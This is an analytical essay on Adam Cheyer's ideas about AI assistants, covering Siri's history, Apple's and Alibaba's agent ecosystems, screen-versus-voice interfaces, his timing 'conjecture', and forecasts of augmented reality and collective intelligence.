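Alibaba's experience in China suggests that people will order through an assistant when it is connected to the shopping and payment services they need. Early in 2026 the company connected its Qwen app to services including the Taobao shopping platform and the payment service Alipay, and gave users vouchers from a promotion worth 3 billion yuan. Qwen reported more than 120 million orders in six days. 爱范儿 cautions that the vouchers gave people a reason to try it once, and that nobody knows how many would come back without them. Alibaba also didn't need to persuade reluctant outside companies to take part, since it owns Taobao, and Alipay belongs to its affiliate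 Ant Group. It made the assistant and the services work together, as Cheyer recommends, but without the open marketplace he wants.

### Apple's second attempt at an ecosystem

Cheyer told Masters of Scale that the original Siri "did all of that", meaning the interface, the transactions and the business model. But he told Info-Tech that the ecosystem, which he called "the whole point of Siri", never happened. In the Info-Tech account, he and Steve Jobs had agreed to launch Siri with about 15 built-in apps and open it to every developer a year later, as Apple had done with the iPhone's App Store. Jobs died the day after the launch, and Apple dropped the plan.

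The two statements probably refer to different things. The 2010 app worked with outside services and was meant to earn commissions from them, but its makers chose the services, and developers could not join on their own. By Cheyer's definition of an ecosystem, Siri had only the beginnings of one. "Never happened" is also a little too strong, because in 2016 Apple let developers connect apps to Siri in a few categories, including ride booking and messaging.

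Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, arrived with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. CNN reported that it could read what is on the screen, operate apps and use information from messages and calendars. In a CNN story carried by KSL, the reporter tried a beta version, which found a dentist's appointment in a text message and looked up a band that a friend had recommended. These abilities are useful, but in Cheyer's terms they are mostly knowing. Snell (2026), in *Siri AI and iPhone apps are the cornerstones of Apple’s hardware strategy*, reported that by mid-November Siri AI could search the content of other companies' apps but could not yet command them to do things. Snell also found it more reliable than the old Siri but sometimes very slow.

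The missing ability to take actions is on its way. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, quotes a notice in which Apple opened a preview to all developers. Developers describe the actions their app can perform, "from checking a delivery to booking a reservation to placing an order", and Siri AI carries them out on request. Apple expects to release this to the public next year. It is quite close to what Viv did, but Apple wants developers to teach Siri AI how to combine actions for complex requests, while Viv was supposed to work that out itself.

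Apple's plan also offers a simple way to choose between Lyft and Uber. Siegler observes that downloading an app amounts to agreeing to use that service through the assistant, so someone who has only Lyft on their phone has already chosen Lyft. The provider keeps its app, and the customer usually has an account and a saved card with the provider. Cheyer and Kittlaus both told CNN that the App Store, the number of Apple devices and the company's reputation for privacy could give Siri AI an edge.

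Developers may be harder to please. They have fought Apple for years over its App Store rules. Before the launch, Siegler (2026) warned in *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem* that they might decide not to work with Siri AI. Some who did work with it had technical complaints. In *What’s Really Happening with Siri AI and Apps* (2026), a Primary Technology podcast episode from nine days after the launch, the maker of the nutrition app Foodnoms described the limits and bugs he had encountered.

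CNN suggested that the industry's business model may now be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Cheyer has said much the same about providers since at least 2025. A company that lets Siri AI complete its orders gives up some of its contact with customers to Apple, and has to trust Apple not to use that against it later. Uber, for example, will have to decide whether to let Siri AI book a ride outright or have it send people to the Uber app to finish, as ChatGPT does.

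## Interfaces and Cheyer's forecasts to 2035

The customer has to look at something and respond to it whether Uber's app or Siri AI completes a booking. Cheyer thinks assistants also handle this badly, because they rely on text chat for tasks that need pictures, maps and buttons.

Cheyer's rule for combining the two is that people should touch or click what is on the screen and ask for anything that isn't. In the 2023 Voicebot interview *Adam Cheyer Co-founder of Siri and Viv Labs*, he said he had explained this to Steve Jobs on the day they met. He told Jobs that many people were wrong to expect voice to replace the graphical interface (the on-screen pictures, buttons and menus that a user clicks or touches). But even good designers can't fit everything a user might want onto one screen, so language has to cover the rest.

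The assistant also has to treat taps and questions as part of the same conversation. If a user taps a hotel and then asks how far it is from the station, the assistant should know which hotel they mean. The right mix depends on the device. A television has plenty of room for pictures but is awkward to type on, a smartwatch can take taps, and a speaker can take only speech. Language is also the best choice for someone who is driving or washing dishes.

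### Planning a trip to Paris

Cheyer often uses travel as an example. In the film *Her*, a man talks to an assistant called Samantha that has a voice but no screen. Cheyer told Info-Tech Research Group that if Samantha recommended a hotel in Paris, he would want to see photos before he agreed to stay there. He would also want maps and timelines. A traveller can see on a map in a few seconds which of ten hotels are near the river, while a chatbot might take ten paragraphs to describe them.

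Then the traveller wonders whether there are dog parks nearby. Few hotel sites have a button for that, and a site with a button for every such question would be unusable, so asking is easier. Ideally the parks would appear on the map the traveller is already looking at.

### How Siri taught beginners

Cheyer calls speech an "expert modality" because people can't browse it. For someone who knows that Siri can book a French restaurant for tomorrow, asking aloud is the fastest way to book. Someone less sure might wonder whether Siri can find a restaurant with a view of the Golden Gate Bridge, and a beginner doesn't know that Siri covers restaurants.

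The 2010 app therefore let people type, tap or talk. A beginner could tap a category such as films and see a menu of the requests Siri could handle, including films starring a particular actor. Someone who typed "ro" to find a romantic comedy would also see rodeos and tea rooms in the list. After choosing romantic comedies and "starring", they could type T and pick Tom Cruise. The suggestions showed users other subjects they could ask about and steered them towards requests that would work.

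Jobs wanted Siri on the iPhone to be voice only, with no typing, and he and Cheyer argued about it. Cheyer thinks assistants that invite people to say anything end up doing less for them, because users feel stupid when a request fails and go back to setting timers.

Cheyer says the 2010 Siri app completed 95% of tasks, and he doubts that any voice assistant has matched this since. The figure is his own, and he doesn't explain how the team counted tasks or whether the figure included requests outside Siri's subjects. Siri's menus must have raised the figure by discouraging people from asking for things it couldn't do. This is good design, but it makes the completion rate a poor measure of how well Siri understood speech.

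Language models have partly solved this problem, since they can say something sensible about almost any subject, but users still have trouble finding out what actions an assistant can take. For *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), Skift connected Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT, which at first said it couldn't use the apps. All three worked after more prompting, but anyone who believed ChatGPT's first answer would have given up. Claude used its travel apps with little trouble, so the fault can be fixed.

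### Maps and live controls in chat

In April 2026 Cheyer was still telling Nagarajan and Mejias that a text chat was the wrong way to plan a trip, a complaint that quickly became outdated. In August, Chris reported in *ChatGPT Maps* (2026) that OpenAI was introducing a separate map page for finding shops, restaurants and other places. By late September, ChatGPT users could plan a trip on an interactive map without leaving the conversation, according to iProfesional's *ChatGPT desafía a Google Maps y ya permite planificar viajes* (2026). Semana's *ChatGPT apuesta por respuestas más visuales con una función que integra mapas* (2026) described a feature that determines from each request whether a map, chart or other tool would be useful.

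OpenAI also gave all ChatGPT users Intelligent UI, which builds small interactive apps inside the chat. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, tried it on everyday tasks and concluded that it wasn't ready for general use. Pathak had already used Claude to make an interactive budgeting tool and a dashboard for a share portfolio, but found the results clunky.

Chat products therefore no longer offer only text, but Cheyer was asking for more than pictures. He complained to Pioneers of AI about assistants that add a row of cards that then scrolls off the page. Once a map has scrolled out of sight, it is no longer "on the screen" in the sense of his rule, and the traveller has to go back and find it. A traveller planning a week in Paris needs a map that stays in place and changes as they talk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks the industry has more work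 to do. He said in August that AI was still waiting for its iPhone moment (Lovejoy, 2026, *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*).

### The web of 1995

Cheyer told Freethink in May 2025 that AI was like the internet of about 1995. Web pages then were static and ugly, and people could do little with them except read. Over the following years, JavaScript made pages interactive, databases supplied them with live information, and shops began selling through them. He expects AI to go through the same process, so that by 2035 every company will know how to offer its services through an assistant.

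The comparison is useful, but the year is a bit late. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995, and Netscape announced JavaScript that December, so his description fits 1994 better.

By April 2026 Cheyer compared AI's stage of development to "about 1996 in the web" and said it was developing more slowly than the web had. He dates the arrival of conversational AI to 2021, so by his count it had made about one year's progress in five. He means progress in interfaces, transactions and business models, since he admits that the models have improved enormously. But ChatGPT gained its map page, trip planner and interactive apps within about three months of 2026. If that pace continues, nine more years looks too long for the interface, though it may be about right for getting thousands of companies to agree on terms.

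### Cheyer's conjecture

Cheyer bases the year 2035 on a pattern he calls the "10-plus theory" or "Cheyer's conjecture". He thinks a new way of using computers arrives about every ten years, with each gap a year longer than the last.

| New way of using computers | Year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and windows, with the Macintosh | 1984 | |
| Web browser | 1995 | 11 |
| iPhone | 2007 | 12 |
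| Conversational assistant | 2021 | 13, counted from 2008 |
| Augmented reality | 2035 (forecast) | 14 |

The pattern holds only because he uses two dates for the smartphone. He counts from 1995 to the iPhone in 2007, then starts the next count from the App Store in 2008. If he used 2007 both times, the conversational assistant would be due in 2020 and augmented reality in 2034. If he used 2008 both times, the gaps would be 11, 13 and 13 years, and would no longer grow by one each time.

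He also had some choice in picking 2021, because no famous assistant came out that year. He uses the midpoint between GPT-3, a model that OpenAI offered to developers in June 2020, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which falls in September 2021. Most people would date the change from ChatGPT, 14 years after the App Store, which would move the next shift to 2037.

Cheyer's justification for 2008 creates a more awkward problem. He says the App Store let every industry take part in mobile computing, and he insists that each new paradigm needs such an ecosystem. But he also says AI doesn't have one yet. By that standard, the conversational assistant hasn't fully arrived, so he can't start counting the years to the next shift.

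He deserves more credit for his original forecast. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Adam Cheyer*, from around 2023, he said he had predicted in 2013 that a conversational interface would become as important as the web and mobile in about 2020 to 2022. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that range, so the forecast was good, and it didn't need a formula. In later interviews he has narrowed the range to 2021, which makes the theory look more precise than it was.

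His wider forecasting record is hard to score. He told Nagarajan and Mejias that in 2004 he made ten predictions for the next decade, including the rise of social networks and the move of data to the cloud. He then watched for events that confirmed them, and when MySpace became the most visited site in the US in 2006, he took it as the signal to help start Change.org. He didn't go through all ten predictions, so it's unclear how many failed.

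### Augmented reality by 2035

Augmented reality (AR) places digital images in a person's view of the real world, usually through glasses. Cheyer sees it as the next step in a long process of freeing people from their desks. The web let them use software on distant machines, phones let them do it while walking, and speech lets them do it when they can't look at a screen. With AR, they wouldn't need separate screens. He compares Apple's Vision Pro headset to the original Siri because it makes people want something that isn't ready for the mass market.

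He says headsets have to become smaller and lighter, with batteries that last longer. He said the Vision Pro couldn't last through a film, but Apple rated the first version for up to two and a half hours of video, so this was true only of long films. Typing and pointing also have to become easier, and the images have to be "world-locked, not eye-locked". If the glasses show a sign on a café wall, the sign must stay on the wall when the wearer turns their head, so the glasses have to track the head's position and redraw the image almost instantly. If a waiter walks past the wall, the glasses must also hide the part of the sign behind him.

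Cheyer's statement that "we don't know how to do that yet" is too strong. The Vision Pro can already fix a window in place in a room, and Snap's 2024 glasses for developers could do the same with images, though their battery lasted only about 45 minutes. The difficulty now is making a device that does this and is light enough to wear all day. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in September 2025 for $799, is much closer to ordinary glasses, but its one small screen stays in the same part of the wearer's view wherever they look. When el Kaliouby asked him about Meta's glasses around the turn of the year, Cheyer called such products useful but "not really" AR. Snap had promised to sell lighter AR glasses to the public in 2026, but a product can be on sale long before most people wear one.

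GESDA's *Augmented experiences*, a technology forecast, also puts consumer AR glasses about ten years away. It predicts that smart glasses will become the main way people use AI. If so, AR might serve more as a better screen for the conversational assistant than as a replacement for it.

Forecasts about AR have been too optimistic before. *A future so close* (Liao and Iliadis, 2021) studied ten years of predictions about AR and noted that the exaggerated early ones had helped motivate investors and attract people to the field. Cheyer has been an adviser to Brilliant Labs, which makes AR glasses, so he has an interest here as well. His forecast is plausible, but I would put little weight on the exact year.

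### Superintelligence and the next wonder

Cheyer told Freethink that he expects the next ten years to be about better interfaces, actions and ecosystems, and "not about superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. He didn't argue that superintelligence is impossible or explain what would prevent it.

He also told Info-Tech in 2025 that the next moment of wonder would probably come from outside AI. He is an amateur magician, and thinks AI resembles magic because people stop being impressed once they get used to it. IBM's Deep Blue amazed people when it beat the world chess champion, but they later dismissed it as mere search. He expects AI to become "boring" infrastructure that changes society a great deal, as the internet did.

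The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, because two of that year's results seem to count as wonders. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a computer had checked the proof. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

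They also show a gap in Cheyer's division between knowing and doing, because a new proof is neither stored information nor a task done for a user, such as booking a table. He did come close to anticipating part of the method, though. Around 2023 he told Jones-Dilworth that language models would need to be combined with logical reasoning to make their output more trustworthy, and a model whose proofs go through a separate checker is one version of that.

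Cheyer was right about how fast the excitement fades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a November 2026 blog post that within days he had almost forgotten an AI-assisted result that would have been one of the best of 2025. Cheyer's defenders could also point out that few people outside mathematics felt anything when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Cheyer defines magic by what each person feels, so this forecast is almost impossible to disprove.

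### Collective intelligence

Cheyer's other candidate for the next breakthrough is collective intelligence, the ability of groups to reason and decide together with the help of software. He says AI won't solve war, hunger or pollution by itself, however clever it becomes, and that people will have to solve these problems together.

He takes this from his mentor Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the mouse, multiple windows, hypertext links and video conferencing in 1968. *Beyond Collaboration, Collective Intelligence?* (Needle, 2008) describes collective intelligence as a key driver of this work. Cheyer took Engelbart out for his birthday a few months before Engelbart died in 2013. Engelbart observed that his inventions were now everywhere, but felt that the world was no closer to solving the problems he had meant them for.

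Cheyer tried to continue that work with GamePlanner.AI, which Airbnb later bought. He described the product to Freethink as "PowerPoint for decision-making". People balance budgets in spreadsheets, but a group with an important decision to make has no obvious program for it. GamePlanner would have given the group a "game plan" that combined AI, a suitable interface and contributions from everyone involved. Cheyer hoped that companies, charities and governments would use it, but he gave few details of how it worked.

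His argument is strongest for problems of agreement. A mathematician can settle whether a proof is correct by checking it, but two countries at war may both fully understand a peace proposal and still refuse to give up the same piece of land. A better planning tool wouldn't change that either, which is a problem for Cheyer as much as for anyone who expects AI to end wars.

Other problems are partly technical, and AI could do more to solve those than he suggests. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the prospect of affordable substitutes made the agreement easier to reach. If AI helped discover much cheaper batteries or fertilizer, governments would have less to argue about.

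AI may also help groups directly, as Cheyer hopes. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements of common ground for small groups of British people discussing political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the experiment did not require participants to make real sacrifices, such as paying a tax or giving up territory.

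### What Cheyer says about risk

Cheyer's concerns about AI are mostly practical. He advised companies to be careful with customer-facing systems, and he told Jones-Dilworth that language models' confident prose was often full of mistakes and that every new technology has unforeseen side effects. His main example was personalization. He thinks companies have pushed it too far to sell more advertising, so people see a narrow range of material and become more polarized.

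Cheyer's most serious warning, which he shares with Engelbart, is that if people don't get better at solving problems together, "we will not survive as a species".

In his interviews with Freethink, Info-Tech, Pioneers of AI, and Nagarajan and Mejias, Cheyer doesn't discuss whether people could lose control of a very capable AI, or whether someone could use one to make a weapon. He came closest at the Freethink event, where he said everyone was asking if superintelligence would "take over everything". He replied that AI wouldn't solve all our problems, which didn't address that question. None of the interviewers pressed him on it, so we can't conclude that he thinks the danger is small.
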